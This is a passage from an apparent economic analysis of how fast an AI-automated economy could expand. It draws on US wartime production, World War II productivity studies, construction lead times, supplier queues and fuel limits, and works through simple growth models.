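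Output levelled off mainly because the military needed less. The production target for 1944 fell from $68.8 billion in January to $62.1 billion in December, and employment at aircraft plants under Army supervision dropped by more than 20 percent during the year. The Air Forces history concludes that the country had the facilities to make more munitions than it did. Labour was becoming scarce in some trades and cities, but growth rates for 1941 to 1943 are still a better guide to how fast industry could expand than rates that include 1944.

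### Orders larger than the economy

In 1942, the military's plans called for more than the country could make. The economist Simon Kuznets raised the problem in a March memo and argued the case alongside Robert Nathan, his colleague at the War Production Board. According to the Board's minutes, Nathan chaired its Planning Committee and Kuznets led the committee's research on production programmes. Edelstein (2001), in *The size of the U.S. armed forces during World War II*, describes how they used national income accounting, then very new, to show that the first war plans were infeasible.

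They compared the total of all orders with everything the economy could produce. Suppose a country can produce $130 billion of goods and services and needs $80 billion of that for civilians, which leaves $50 billion for war. These figures are close to the American ones for 1943 in 1939 prices. If the army, navy and other agencies order $70 billion of goods, each order might look reasonable on its own, but factories cannot fill them all. The factories could start work on everything and leave much of it unfinished, with scarce steel tied up in tanks that have no engines.

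Shortages were already stopping some assembly lines in the summer of 1942, and in July the government cut its shipbuilding programme because yards lacked steel plate, valves and engines. During the first 20 months after the country entered the war, more types of munitions were behind schedule than on schedule. Officials had deliberately set some aircraft schedules unrealistically high to push manufacturers harder. Edelstein finds that Kuznets and Nathan's analysis immediately affected war spending in 1942 and 1943. Their concern for civilian living standards continued to shape the war economy after that.

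Even when total orders are feasible, one missing part can hold up production. In 1940, the main shortages were of factories and machine tools. Once in use, the new tools could consume metal faster than mills and smelters could supply it. When metal supplies improved, companies ran short of components such as bearings, valves and small electric motors. By 1944, the main shortage was of workers.

### Rationing steel, copper and aluminium

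The government first tried to manage shortages by ranking orders, so that a factory had to fill an A-1 order before an A-2 order. Officials had an incentive to give their own projects the top rating, and contractors passed that rating on to their suppliers. Soon so many orders were rated A-1 that the rating meant little. The government divided A-1 into ten grades and later added higher ratings such as AAA, but ranking could not work while the top-rated orders alone exceeded supply.

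The Controlled Materials Plan, which the Board announced in November 1942, limited quantities instead. It covered only steel, copper and aluminium. Seven agencies, including the War Department, the Navy and the office for civilian supplies, stated how much of each metal they needed. The Board compared their requests with expected production and gave each agency a fixed amount. Agencies divided their shares among their main contractors, who passed ration numbers down through their suppliers to the mills. Anyone who cheated risked a $10,000 fine and a year in prison.

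Requests always exceeded supply. In one quarter, the agencies asked for 19.6 million tons of carbon steel, while mills shipped about 15 million tons a quarter in 1944. Controlling three metals was also meant to limit demand for everything else, because an agency without enough steel for a tank had no use for the tank's engine or crew.

Landon-Lane and Rockoff (1996), in *The Paradox of Planning*, argue that the plan came too late to deserve the credit many historians give it for the success of the mobilisation. It began as a trial in April 1943 and became compulsory in July. Munitions output passed $5 billion a month that summer and stayed near that level through 1944, so most of the increase had already happened. They think weapons were slow to appear in 1942 mostly because factories take time to build, and that output would have surged in 1943 even without the plan. They also point out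 that the plan controlled fewer materials than the scheme it replaced and left more decisions to agencies and contractors.

The timing is strong evidence that the plan didn't cause the boom, though rationing may still have prevented waste once output was high. Landon-Lane and Rockoff go further and compare the mobilisation to the California gold rush of 1849, in which people rushed towards profits without a central plan. That comparison understates the role of the government, which had banned car production, paid for most of the new aircraft plants and bought nearly all the weapons.

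## What does the wartime record show about fast industrial growth?

American weapons became cheaper as factories made more of them, but economists disagree about whether the war made manufacturing as a whole more efficient. Like the war, an industrial explosion would suddenly change what factories make. If such changes waste a lot of labour and capital, calculations based on peacetime efficiency will overestimate how fast industry can grow.

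### Did manufacturing become less productive?

Economists usually judge efficiency by total factor productivity, which is output per combined unit of labour and capital. Field (2023), in *The Decline of U.S. Manufacturing Productivity Between 1941 and 1948*, calculates that total factor productivity in US manufacturing fell by 3.7 percent a year between 1941 and 1944, and by 1.4 percent a year between 1941 and 1948. The total fall was about 10 percent over either period. Between 1929 and 1941, productivity had grown by about 3 percent a year.

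The calculation gives labour a weight of 0.7 and capital a weight of 0.3. For 1941 to 1948, in percent a year, it is:

productivity growth = output growth − 0.7 × labour growth − 0.3 × capital growth

1.98 − 0.7 × 1.94 − 0.3 × 6.75 = −1.40

Output and hours worked grew at almost the same pace, so output per hour barely changed. The fall in productivity comes from the growth of capital, much of which was plant the government had paid for during the war. In a 2018 calculation that counted only private capital, Field found that capital grew 3.9 percent a year and productivity fell just 0.55 percent a year. Some of the government's equipment could only make things that nobody ordered after 1945. The larger figure therefore partly reflects wartime capital that was useless in peacetime, rather than how well people used the rest.

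Field blames the fall mainly on the sudden change in products, which made much of workers' experience irrelevant. Shortages made the fall worse from 1942. Companies hoarded scarce materials, and production stopped and started as plants ran out of supplies. Officials and manufacturers also cared more about getting weapons quickly than making them efficiently.

Robert Gordon, an economist at Northwestern University, takes the opposite view. In his 2016 book *The Rise and Fall of American Growth*, he calls the war perhaps the most important cause of a great leap in American productivity. According to *Impact of World War II on the Growth of U.S. Potential Output* (Field 2017), Gordon's figures show total factor productivity in the whole economy growing by 1.8 percent a year in the 1930s and 3.4 percent a year in the 1940s. Gordon argues that what happened in the shipyards happened throughout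 manufacturing, and that the gains lasted because people "do not forget" better methods.

Gordon and Field disagree partly because they measure different things. Gordon's figures for the 1940s start in 1940, when millions of people were unemployed and many plants were partly idle. Bringing idle machines back into use raises output per unit of capital even if production methods don't improve. His figures also cover the whole economy, and Field agrees that productivity outside farming and government grew between 1941 and 1948, by 1.29 percent a year. But most of that growth came from shops and wholesalers, railways, and electricity and gas companies, which got little new equipment during the war.

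Field also accepts that munitions workers learned a great deal, but he argues that most of it applied only to products that factories had stopped making by the end of the war. For example, builders who couldn't get structural steel developed wooden supports for factory roofs, which were of little use once steel was available again. Meanwhile, nobody was getting better at making cars, refrigerators or televisions. Crafts (2016), in a review of Gordon's *The Rise and Fall of American Growth*, agrees that productivity grew fastest in the middle of the century but finds Gordon's claim about the war unpersuasive.

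### How many B-24s is a B-29 worth?

Estimates of wartime industrial growth depend heavily on how statisticians price new weapons. The B-29 bomber cost about three times as much as the B-24, but it flew further, carried more, and had a pressurised cabin and a computerised system for aiming its guns. Some of the extra cost reflected a better aircraft, and some may have been inflation.

Suppose a plant makes 100 B-24s one year and 100 B-29s the next, using twice as much labour and capital. If a B-29 counts as three B-24s, output has tripled and productivity has risen by half. If it counts as 1.5 B-24s, productivity has fallen by a quarter.

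Statisticians ask carmakers how much a new model's features added to production costs, and they estimate the value of better computer performance from market prices. Field points out that neither method works for heavy bombers, because the government was the only buyer and there was no real market for the planes. An essay from the Independent Institute, an American think tank, goes further, arguing that official output figures for 1941 to 1945 have no sound basis because the command economy made all prices suspect.

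Field converts the value of manufacturing output into real terms with price indexes for consumer goods, although munitions made up roughly 40 percent of manufacturing in 1944. To cancel out the fall in productivity between 1941 and 1944, total output would have to be about 12 percent higher than he estimates. That would require real munitions output to be about 30 percent higher:

0.12 ÷ 0.40 = 0.30

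An error of that size is plausible because a B-29 might be worth anything from one to three B-24s, so the wartime fall of 3.7 percent a year is very uncertain. Comparing 1941 with 1948 is more reliable, because manufacturers mostly made civilian goods in both years. It suggests that manufacturing productivity fell slightly or stayed about level, a poor result after twelve years of rapid improvement.

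### Aircraft plants that learned under pressure

Wartime industry looks much better in studies of individual products. *Learning by Necessity* (Ilzetzki, 2023) finds that after January 1942, hours worked and floor space at aircraft plants both grew about 2.5-fold, while the number of aircraft they made grew 3.5-fold. The plants were making about 40 percent more aircraft with the same labor and floor space. The gain was far larger by weight, because the aircraft were getting bigger.

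It is harder to show that large orders caused the improvement. The military preferred to order from plants it expected to deliver, so plants that were already good built up more experience. Ilzetzki finds that the production lines with the most experience had already been more productive a year earlier. Older studies therefore probably overestimated how much plants learned from production itself.

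To get around this, Ilzetzki used data on 204 production lines at 61 plants and looked for changes in orders that were unrelated to a plant's performance. Commanders chose between broad types of aircraft, such as bombers, fighters and transports, according to how the war was going. In August 1943, for example, the Army Air Forces lost 60 of 376 bombers in a raid on Schweinfurt in Germany, which was beyond the range of fighter escorts. The losses convinced them that bombers needed escorts, which raised demand for fighters whether or not a particular fighter plant was efficient. Ilzetzki therefore predicted each line's orders from the output of all the other lines making the same type of aircraft.

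When demand for a production line's aircraft rose by 1 percent, the line's output per hour rose by about a third of a percent within a year. Total factor productivity rose by a similar amount. At that rate, a plant whose orders doubled would become about 26 percent more productive. At plants that had been running their equipment for long hours at the start of the war, the gain in output per hour was 60 percent larger than at less busy plants, and the gain in total factor productivity was twice as large. Ilzetzki's explanation is that a busy plant can't meet new orders just by adding shifts, so it has more reason to look for better methods.

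Before the war, workers built aircraft almost by hand. By the end of the war, nearly half of the plants had adopted mass-production techniques, such as moving assembly lines and standard parts. Plants that had built more aircraft were more likely to adopt these techniques, but only if they were already busy when the war began. Manufacturers also sent more work to smaller "feeder" plants, whose share of the hours needed to build an aircraft rose from 10 percent to 30 percent at the typical plant.

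These results compare aircraft plants with one another. They don't measure how much output other industries lost when aircraft makers took their workers and materials, so productivity across manufacturing as a whole could still have fallen.

### Experience, time and equipment

Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, examined a much wider range of products. They collected 152 monthly records of the labour needed to make ships, aircraft and vehicles, as well as the overall fall in unit cost for more than 500 military products. They wanted to separate the effect of experience from improvements that would have happened anyway, such as better methods borrowed from other industries. In simplified form, they added a time trend to the experience curve:

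log(unit cost) = constant − b × log(cumulative production) − r × time

As before, b measures the effect of experience, while r measures the steady fall in cost over time. The two are hard to tell apart in peacetime because output usually grows at a fairly steady rate, so the logarithm of cumulative production rises almost in a straight line with time. Wartime output, by contrast, rose quickly and then fell. Ford's production of the M-20 armoured car peaked at 400 a month in September 1943 and had dropped sharply by the following spring, but the labour needed for each vehicle kept falling.

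Lafond and colleagues conclude that experience and time each account for about half of the fall in costs, though the split varies widely between products. So an industry that makes ten years' worth of goods in two years gets all the benefit of the extra experience, but only two years of the improvements that come with time, unless AI speeds those up too.

Gains from new equipment can also be mistaken for learning. The hours needed to build a Liberty ship, a standard wartime cargo vessel, fell sharply, and early research credited workers' and managers' growing experience. In 2001, the economist Peter Thompson used better data on the shipyards' capital and found that most of the improvement came from additional equipment, as Lafond and colleagues recount. But Ilzetzki's results barely change after allowing for floor space and new machinery, so equipment doesn't explain everything.

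Better methods would lower automated industry's capital-output ratio and so speed up its growth, but extra cranes and welding machines would not, even if they halved the hours of work.

### Cheaper products in a less productive sector

A sector can become less productive even while its new products are getting cheaper to make. Suppose every factory worker makes $20 worth of cars an hour. Then 40 percent of the workers switch to aircraft, which they have never made before, and produce only $10 worth an hour. Their hourly output grows by 20 percent a year, while the remaining car workers still produce $20 worth an hour.

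| Output per hour | Car workers | Aircraft workers | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the switch | $20 | none | $20.00 |
| First year | $20 | $10.00 | $16.00 |
| Second year | $20 | $12.00 | $16.80 |
| Third year | $20 | $14.40 | $17.76 |
| Fourth year | $20 | $17.28 | $18.91 |

Someone who studied only the aircraft plants would see rapid progress every year, but the sector as a whole would still be 5 percent less productive in the fourth year than before the switch. If everyone then went back to making cars, most of what the aircraft workers had learned would go to waste. Field argues that roughly this happened during the war.

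But if they kept making aircraft for one more year, the average would pass $20. An automated economy would also keep making the same kinds of products, because it would need machinery, metals and construction for as long as it grew. Its losses from changing products would therefore be more temporary than during the war, when industry switched products twice in about five years.

The losses would still slow the start, and Binder's model of the transition doesn't include them. Suppose industry became 10 percent less productive, as Field estimates for the war. With depreciation of 8 percent, a growth rate of 0.60 a year would fall to:

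(0.60 + 0.08) × 0.9 − 0.08 = 0.53

This would add about half a year to the 4.5 years that output takes to double in the earlier calculation, where the automated sector receives 13 percent of GDP. A loss of that size would slow an industrial explosion slightly but would not prevent it.

### How well the comparison holds

The war provides good evidence that a country can multiply its output of particular goods within two or three years if the government sets clear priorities and pays for the factories. It provides much less evidence about how fast capital can reproduce itself, because the government mostly wanted weapons. Manufacturing capital could probably have grown faster if the government's main goal had been to build more factories.

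Machine tools are a better guide to how fast capital goods can multiply. Their output roughly doubled between 1941 and August 1942, but the industry was small and could take workers and metal from a much larger economy. An automated economy would have to expand its steel mills and power stations too.

The shortage of workers makes the war a pessimistic guide to how fast industry could grow with robots. Ilzetzki finds that the typical aircraft plant was busiest at the end of 1942, when it ran the equivalent of about 87 hours a week with a full first shift, or 52 percent of the 168 hours available. The peacetime figure was about 60 hours. Enough robots to staff every hour would have nearly doubled the use of the same buildings, provided that metal and parts kept up. By the end of 1943, the typical plant was losing about 7 percent of its hours to absent workers. Robots would not need the prize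 draws for perfect attendance, visiting nurses and childcare that companies tried in order to keep people at work.

However, an economy that was already busy when automation arrived would have less slack than the United States had in 1940, apart from the nights and weekends when its machines stood idle.

### What better management could fix

AI managers could probably have reduced some of the waste. Assembly lines needed thousands of parts to arrive in the right order, which took an enormous amount of clerical work. Many executives told researchers after the war that subcontracting was more trouble than it was worth, partly because their managers were already overloaded. Copies of a capable AI system could do both the clerical work and the managing without years of training.

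AI could also spread good methods faster. A 1945 study of wartime shipbuilding, which Lafond and colleagues cite, found that the pace of cost reduction varied more between shipyards than between types of ship within the same yard. This suggests management made a big difference. If AI ran every yard, the others could copy the best yard's methods almost immediately, although they might still need its equipment.

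Hoarding would be harder to stop. A company that expects steel to run short has a good reason to stockpile it, and so would an AI working for that company. Better forecasts would help only if companies trusted that they would get their share, and that trust depends as much on contracts or government rationing as on intelligence.

Other problems were physical, at least by the time they became urgent. By April 1942, Japan had cut off almost all of America's natural rubber, and the country had effectively no source of its own. According to *The U.S. Rubber Famine during World War II*, many people had foreseen the danger, and the country could have reduced it by stockpiling, by growing guayule (a shrub that contains rubber) or by making synthetic rubber. Better planning before the war could have prevented much of the shortage, but once the imports stopped, even excellent managers would have had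 to wait for new synthetic rubber plants.

Aircraft makers faced a similar wait for factory space, even though aircraft had some of the highest priority of any wartime product. Ilzetzki finds that spending on buildings was most closely related to the floor space in use nine months later. AI could shorten the part of that delay caused by late deliveries and poor scheduling, but it would still take time to build factories and install machines.

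## How long do factories, power plants and mines take to build?

Builders in China can finish a car factory in under a year, while a recent American nuclear reactor took more than ten years. Construction times like these slow growth even when there are enough robots to do the work, because a factory's steel and machinery produce nothing until it opens.

A new plant can be delayed by permitting, waiting for suppliers to reach its order, construction, and commissioning, which means testing and adjusting the plant until it works properly. Only construction and commissioning tie up materials. *The IEA Weighs in*, a newsletter's summary of research by the International Energy Agency (IEA), puts the lead time for a large power transformer, from order to delivery, at two to three years. Binder estimates that the manufacturing itself takes about three months, and the customer spends the rest of the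 lead time in a queue.

### From groundbreaking to first output

The times in this table run from the start of construction to first production, except where noted. They leave out permits and most queues.

| | Typical time | Fast case |
|---|---|---|
| Car or battery factory, China | 10–12 months | 8 months (Tesla, Shanghai, 2019) |
| Car or battery factory, West | 2 years or more | About 1.5 years (Tesla, Texas, 2020–21) |
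| Existing US car plant, refitted | 8–10 months | 6 months |
| Advanced chip factory | 3.5 years (TSMC, Arizona, 2021–24) | 2.25 years (TSMC, Taiwan, 2018–20) |
| AI data centre | 1–2 years | 4 months (xAI, Memphis, 2024, in an existing building) |
| Solar farm | About a year | About 6 months |
| Gas power station | 2–3 years | About a year, for turbines without a steam stage |
| Nuclear reactor | 5–6 years in China, 10 in the US | 4 years (Kashiwazaki-Kariwa 6, Japan, 1992–96) |
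| Mine | 4–5 years | 5 years including exploration (Kakula, DR Congo, 2016–21) |

Denain and Rivière use Tesla's Shanghai plant as a guide to robot factories because assembling a car is mechanically similar to assembling a humanoid. Tesla signed an agreement with the city in July 2018, broke ground in January 2019 and was making trial cars eight months later. The 168 days often quoted for construction seem to be working days, or about eight months.

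Constructing a factory building is usually easier than installing and testing precise equipment, working out the production process and training people to run it. Refitting an old plant avoids most of the construction, which saves a year or more in the West. Ford took 8 to 10 months to convert a 3-million-square-foot plant in Louisville, Kentucky, to make electric vehicles. In China, refitting saves little time because new plants go up just as fast.

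Equipment takes even longer in a chip factory. TSMC, the largest contract chipmaker, announced its first Arizona factory in May 2020 and started construction 11 months later. The first tools arrived 20 months after that, and volume production began another two years later. TSMC blamed part of the delay on a shortage of workers who knew how to install the equipment, a problem that capable robots could solve.

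AI could also take over much of the office work. A specialist in chip yields, writing in *why agi may not significantly accelerate chip manufacturing*, thinks it could plan factories ten times faster and do engineers' work 100 to 1,000 times faster. But the specialist thinks chip manufacturing as a whole may not speed up much. One possible reason is that a wafer takes about three months to pass through an advanced factory. Engineers who change an early step may have to wait most of that time to test the finished chips, however quickly they can analyse the results.

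Data centres can be built much faster, especially inside an existing building. In 2024, the AI company xAI filled a disused appliance factory in Memphis, Tennessee, with 100,000 AI chips in 122 days. AI training started only 19 days after the first rack of servers arrived. The company brought in gas turbines so that it didn't have to wait for a full grid connection.

Nuclear power is at the other extreme. The owners of Vogtle 3, a reactor in Georgia, applied for a licence in 2008 and received it in 2012. They poured the first concrete for the reactor in 2013, loaded fuel in October 2022 and began commercial operation in July 2023. Licensing took about four years, construction took nine and a half years, and commissioning took nine months.

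Mines are known for taking even longer. Those that opened in the 2010s took over 16 years on average from discovery to production, but companies spent more than 12 of those years exploring the deposit and studying whether it would be profitable. The Kakula copper mine took only five years from discovery to production. A company that was confident of demand could skip some of the studies, at the risk of building a few bad mines.

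### Waiting for turbines and grid connections

Gas turbines now have a lead time of about five years, according to *The IEA Weighs in*. *Renewables and Power Outlook 2026*, by the consultancy Rystad Energy, reports that manufacturers' order books are full for the next three years. Turbine orders rose 70 percent in 2025, according to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, published in April 2026. High-end computer memory has a lead time of one to two years, and the IEA expects the shortage of memory for AI chips to last until at least the end of 2027.

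Manufacturers could shorten these queues by building more factories, but many fear being left with too much capacity if the boom ends. The newsletter expects modest expansion at existing plants and few new ones. Transformer makers have been bolder, adding 86 gigavolt-amperes of manufacturing capacity in 2025, according to Rystad Energy. Rystad expects them to add more each year through 2028, when the annual addition should approach 160 gigavolt-amperes.

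Part of the wait for a grid connection comes from rules and studies. Projects totalling more than 2,500 gigawatts, including power plants, batteries and large users such as data centres, are waiting to connect worldwide, according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand is set to grow strongly to 2030*. The IEA estimates that up to 1,600 gigawatts could connect in the near term if grid operators used better technology and more flexible rules. For example, a data centre could connect sooner if it agreed to use less power when the grid was busy. Almost two-thirds of the queue might therefore clear without waiting for new power lines, although some of the projects will probably never go ahead.

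### The AI data-centre boom

AI data centres are a useful test of how fast industry can expand today when money is plentiful. Five technology companies invested more than $400 billion in 2025, mostly in data centres, and the IEA expected them to invest 75 percent more in 2026. Their capital investment now exceeds global investment in oil and natural gas production.

The growth rates in this table come from the IEA's April report, and the doubling times follow from them.

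| | Growth | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity of the most advanced AI data centres | More than tripled in 18 months | Under a year |
| Investment by the five companies, 2025–26 | 75% | 1.2 years |
| Electricity used by AI data centres, 2025 | 50% | 1.7 years |
| Electricity used by all data centres, 2025 | 17% | 4.4 years |
| Electricity used by AI data centres, 2025–30 (forecast) | Triples | 3.2 years |
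| Electricity used by all data centres, 2025–30 (forecast) | 485 to 950 terawatt-hours | 5.2 years |

The first row shows that an industry can double its physical capacity in a year with human workers and ordinary construction methods. That industry could do so partly because it was small. All the world's data centres will use only about 3 percent of global electricity in 2030, so AI companies could outbid other customers for chips, electricians and power equipment. American aircraft makers had a similar advantage in 1941.

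The IEA expects electricity use by AI data centres to grow more slowly as the industry gets bigger, doubling about every three years until 2030, roughly half the pace of 2025. It kept its overall forecast close to the previous year's, even though investment had soared, because it thought shortages made faster growth unlikely. In a presentation for the IEA, *Key questions on energy and AI*, Kauf (2026) lists the main shortages as gas turbines, transformers, grid connections, new transmission lines, memory and advanced packaging, the step that joins chips together.

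The agency's *World Energy Outlook*, published in November 2026, raised the forecast only slightly. Kitson's *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030* (2026) puts it at about 1,000 terawatt-hours. Grid connections and shortages of packaging, memory and power equipment were still limiting growth, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026). Companies want to build far more data centres than the grid can support. In some of the main growth markets, planned data centres would need more electricity than everyone there now uses at peak times, according to the Chinese financial site Eastmoney's *国际能源署：数据中心投资激增或使全球电网不堪重负* (2026). Fewer than 100 large AI projects would together need 50 gigawatts, about Britain's peak demand. Rystad Energy thinks over half of the power capacity data-centre developers have announced is unlikely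 to exist even by 2035.

Some companies are trying to avoid the grid by generating power on site. In the United States, about a fifth of the data-centre projects with their own gas power had started clearing land or building by April. AI computing causes sudden swings in power demand, so a reliable on-site plant needs 30 to 70 percent more generating capacity than the data centre uses. The extra capacity requires more turbines, which are already scarce. The IEA says on-site generation may not be faster for large numbers of data centres.

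This is evidence that an industrial explosion would start slowly. The companies had the money and many were in a hurry, but they couldn't buy power equipment that nobody had the capacity to make. It is weaker evidence about how fast automated industry could grow later, because turbine makers would then have been expanding alongside their customers. Today they have good reason to expand cautiously, because a turbine factory built for a boom that ended would lose money for years, and the IEA warns that data-centre growth depends on investors' mood. The IEA also thinks growth after 2030 could be faster than its central forecast if investment relieves the shortages.

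### How a delay slows compounding

A simple model shows how much delays matter. Suppose an economy reinvests everything, and each dollar of working capital produces k dollars of new capital a year. With no delay and no depreciation, it grows at the rate k. Now suppose new capital takes L years to start working. The machines that start work today came from the economy as it was L years ago. If the economy grows at rate g, it was smaller then by a factor of exp(−gL), so:

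g = k × exp(−gL)

The growth rate appears on both sides of the equation, so trial and error is the easiest way to solve it. With k at 0.8 and a lag of half a year, a guess of 0.59 gives 0.8 × exp(−0.295), or 0.596, which is close enough. The next table shows annual growth rates for other lags, with doubling times in brackets.

| Lag | k = 0.8 | k = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 (10 months) | 2.00 (4 months) |
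| 3 months | 0.68 (12 months) | 1.41 (6 months) |
| 6 months | 0.59 (14 months) | 1.13 (7 months) |
| 1 year | 0.49 (17 months) | 0.85 (10 months) |
| 2 years | 0.38 (22 months) | 0.60 (14 months) |
| 5 years | 0.24 (2.9 years) | 0.35 (2.0 years) |

A long lag slows a fast-growing economy more than a slow-growing one. If the economy would otherwise grow by 2 percent a year, a two-year lag lengthens the doubling time only from 35 years to 36, because the economy was almost the same size two years earlier. With k at 2, the same lag cuts growth by 70 percent, because the machines starting work today come from an economy that was only 30 percent of today's size.

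This affects which improvements raise growth most. At k = 2 and a two-year lag, doubling the productivity of capital would raise growth from 0.60 to 0.80, while halving the lag would raise it to 0.85. At k = 0.8 and a six-month lag, doubling productivity would raise growth from 0.59 to 0.98, while halving the lag would raise it only to 0.68. Cheaper machines or longer operating hours therefore help most in an economy that doubles every year, but doubling every few months requires faster construction.

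The model gives all capital the same lag. In reality, a machine tool might be ready in weeks and a chip factory in years, and the slow items have an effect out of proportion to their cost. Suppose k is 0.8, nine-tenths of capital takes three months and a tenth takes five years. The growth rate then has to satisfy:

g × [0.9 × exp(0.25g) + 0.1 × exp(5g)] = 0.8

Equipment that takes five years to build lowers growth to 0.43 a year, so the economy doubles in 1.6 years. It would double in one year if everything took three months to build. Work on the slow equipment has to start five years early, in the quantities needed by an economy 8.6 times as large. If only a hundredth of capital took five years, growth would be 0.60 a year and the doubling time 1.2 years. Builders in a fast-growing economy would therefore try hard to avoid slow projects, for example by building solar farms instead of nuclear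 reactors.

### The lags in Binder's estimates

Binder's headline estimates use a six-month lag for structures, which allows for a year of construction. The lag is half the construction time because builders use materials gradually. If a factory takes a year to build, its foundations might be laid a year before they become useful, but the last machines are installed just before it opens, so the average delay is six months. A year is the usual construction time for a factory in China and about half the usual time in the West.

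Western construction speeds would do less damage than that difference suggests. Structures make up about half of new capital in his fastest-growing economy. In a version of the equation above with half of capital in structures, a one-month lag for equipment and a no-lag growth rate of 0.79, the results are:

| Construction time for structures | Growth rate | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.65 | 1.1 years |
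| 2 years | 0.56 | 1.2 years |
| 4 years | 0.45 | 1.5 years |

These rates exclude Binder's allowance for mining, which lowers growth slightly more. They support his conclusion in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that even with construction delays, the economy would double in well under two years.

The shortcut of counting half the construction time works well for short projects but badly for very long ones. At a growth rate of 0.6 per year, a two-year project with steady spending effectively costs about 6 percent more than the shortcut predicts. For a ten-year nuclear project, the delay multiplies the effective cost of the materials by 67, while the shortcut gives 20. Both figures are so high that nobody would build the reactor unless construction became much faster.

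Commissioning has to be counted separately because almost all the materials are in place by then, so the whole period counts instead of half. The difference matters for chip factories, which can spend many months testing equipment before volume production. Binder's first calculation doesn't account for commissioning separately. Later in his series, he gives each industry its own construction lag and adds commissioning time for 19 of them, including metals, mining, chemicals, chipmaking and electric power. He also counts the time goods spend in production and transport. For example, iron and steel take about three days to make, while an airliner takes 9 to 12 months to assemble.

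For an economy run by AI, Binder then assumes that regulatory delays disappear, which would be a political choice, and that construction takes as little time as the fastest projects on record. Robot crews would work around the clock and prefabricate more of each building. Commissioning would take about a third as long as now. Better management can't shorten every step, because concrete needs time to harden and furnace linings need time to cure.

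With these assumptions, the growth rate is 0.68 a year at emergency hours, compared with 0.79 without lags. His simpler method gives 0.63 for similar lags. This agreement suggests the arithmetic is right, but both results depend on industry matching its best projects almost everywhere. Tesla had strong support from Shanghai's government and an experienced local construction industry. Repeating that speed at thousands of sites at once would be harder, although experienced AI managers and robot crews would be much easier to copy than human ones.

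### Should time in a queue count?

Binder leaves supplier queues out of his lags. He argues that a backlog shows how many orders are ahead of a customer, not how long the product takes to make. For most of a three-year wait for a transformer, the manufacturer hasn't put any copper or steel into it, so those materials are free for other uses.

He is right about steady growth. If turbine makers expanded as fast as their customers, a power company could order a turbine years before it needed one, and the wait would do it little harm. A queue mostly determines who gets the turbines. The manufacturer's capacity determines how many are made each year, and the growth calculation already counts that capacity.

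At the start of an industrial explosion, though, demand would jump before suppliers had expanded. Suppose a manufacturer makes 100 turbines a year and has orders for 300. A new customer would wait three years if output stayed the same. If output began to double every year, the wait would be t years, where:

144 × (2^t − 1) = 300

The left side is the number of turbines the manufacturer makes in t years, and solving for t gives a wait of 1.6 years. With a five-year backlog, the wait would be 2.2 years. If the manufacturer also needed a year to open its first new production line, the waits would be 2.3 and 2.9 years. Fast expansion therefore shortens a queue considerably but can't clear it at once.

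Expanding that fast would be harder if every industry were trying to do it at once. Today, a turbine maker can get more castings, machine tools and engineers by outbidding other buyers. If every industry were expanding, the casting companies would have full order books too, and so would the companies that make their furnaces. American factories had the same problem during the war.

The capacity limits in Binder's model of the transition already account for some of this delay, so adding today's lead times to his four or five years would count part of it twice. But the model has only 71 industries, so it could miss a shortage of turbines if other machinery was plentiful. Its planner also orders everything years in advance, whereas real suppliers would have to be convinced that demand would last.

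Some of today's queues would be easier to shorten than they look. Manufacturers are limiting their expansion partly for financial reasons, and governments or large customers could pay for new plants, as the US government did for aircraft plants. Factories and machine makers could also pay to move ahead of less urgent customers. Many power projects don't need gas turbines, though they would still need transformers and grid connections. Renewables made up 89 percent of the generating capacity added worldwide in 2025, according to Rystad Energy, and the cost of battery storage has halved in five years.

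Queues might add a year or two to the first doubling. That makes the upper half of the earlier range of four to eight years more likely than the lower half, unless manufacturers expand before robots can do most of the work. After the first doubling, queues would slow growth only where suppliers couldn't keep up with their customers. Among the industries that automation depends on, chipmaking is the most likely to fall behind. In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, Forethought judges that chip production probably has the longest delay of the three ways to improve AI, and even TSMC's fast case took more than two years.

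## Would energy, minerals or chips run short?

Oil would run short within one or two doublings of industry, and replacing it with solar power would slow growth considerably. Poorer ores would make metals more expensive but would have little effect on the growth rate. Chips are harder to judge, because the limit is how fast a few very specialised companies can expand.

### How far oil, gas and coal would stretch

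The world has extracted about 1,570 billion barrels of oil and could recover roughly 1,500 billion more. In Part 1 of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder estimates that about a third of the oil used so far, or 500 billion barrels, went into building today's capital. Doubling that capital would take another 500 billion barrels, plus 200 to 500 billion for transport and other uses during construction. Most of the oil left after that would be expensive to extract. Onshore Middle Eastern fields break even at about $27 a barrel, compared with $65 for oil sands and $90 for Arctic oil.

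An economy four times today's size would need three more copies of today's capital:

3 × 500 billion = 1,500 billion barrels

That is all the remaining oil, so Binder says in his main text that a fourfold economy would largely exhaust oil reserves. In his appendix, he allows for other uses of oil and puts the limit at about twice today's capital. In both cases he assumes that the new economy copies everything, including homes, so an economy that built mostly factories might grow somewhat larger.

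Natural gas would last longer, because people have used only 16 percent of the recoverable supply. Growing the economy fivefold would raise that to about 48 percent. There is also enough coal in the ground for that growth, although by then mines would be deeper and need about 2.5 times as much capital per tonne. Companies can turn both gas and coal into liquid fuel. Binder rules out heavy use of coal because burning that much would be catastrophic for the climate. This limit is political, since a government that cared more about winning a race than about the climate could burn the coal anyway.

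### Running industry on electricity

To estimate how much electricity a switch away from fossil fuels would require, Binder replaces all fuel in his model with electricity. He assumes that one unit of electricity does the work of three units of fuel, because electric motors waste much less energy than engines. Total electricity demand then rises by 42 percent. The ratio is probably too high for furnaces, which already turn much of their fuel's energy into useful heat, and the fastest-growing economy would need furnaces to make a lot of steel.

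The table shows annual growth rates if a single technology supplied all the electricity, with doubling times in brackets. The columns use American cost estimates and projections for each year. All the figures assume emergency hours and no construction lags.

| Power source | 2023 costs | 2030 costs | 2035 costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar without storage | 0.61 (1.1 years) | 0.68 (1.0 year) | 0.74 (0.9 years) |
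| Solar with four-hour batteries | 0.37 (1.9 years) | 0.45 (1.5 years) | 0.49 (1.4 years) |
| Wind | 0.57 (1.2 years) | 0.65 (1.1 years) | 0.67 (1.0 year) |
| Nuclear | 0.48 (1.4 years) | 0.50 (1.4 years) | 0.51 (1.4 years) |

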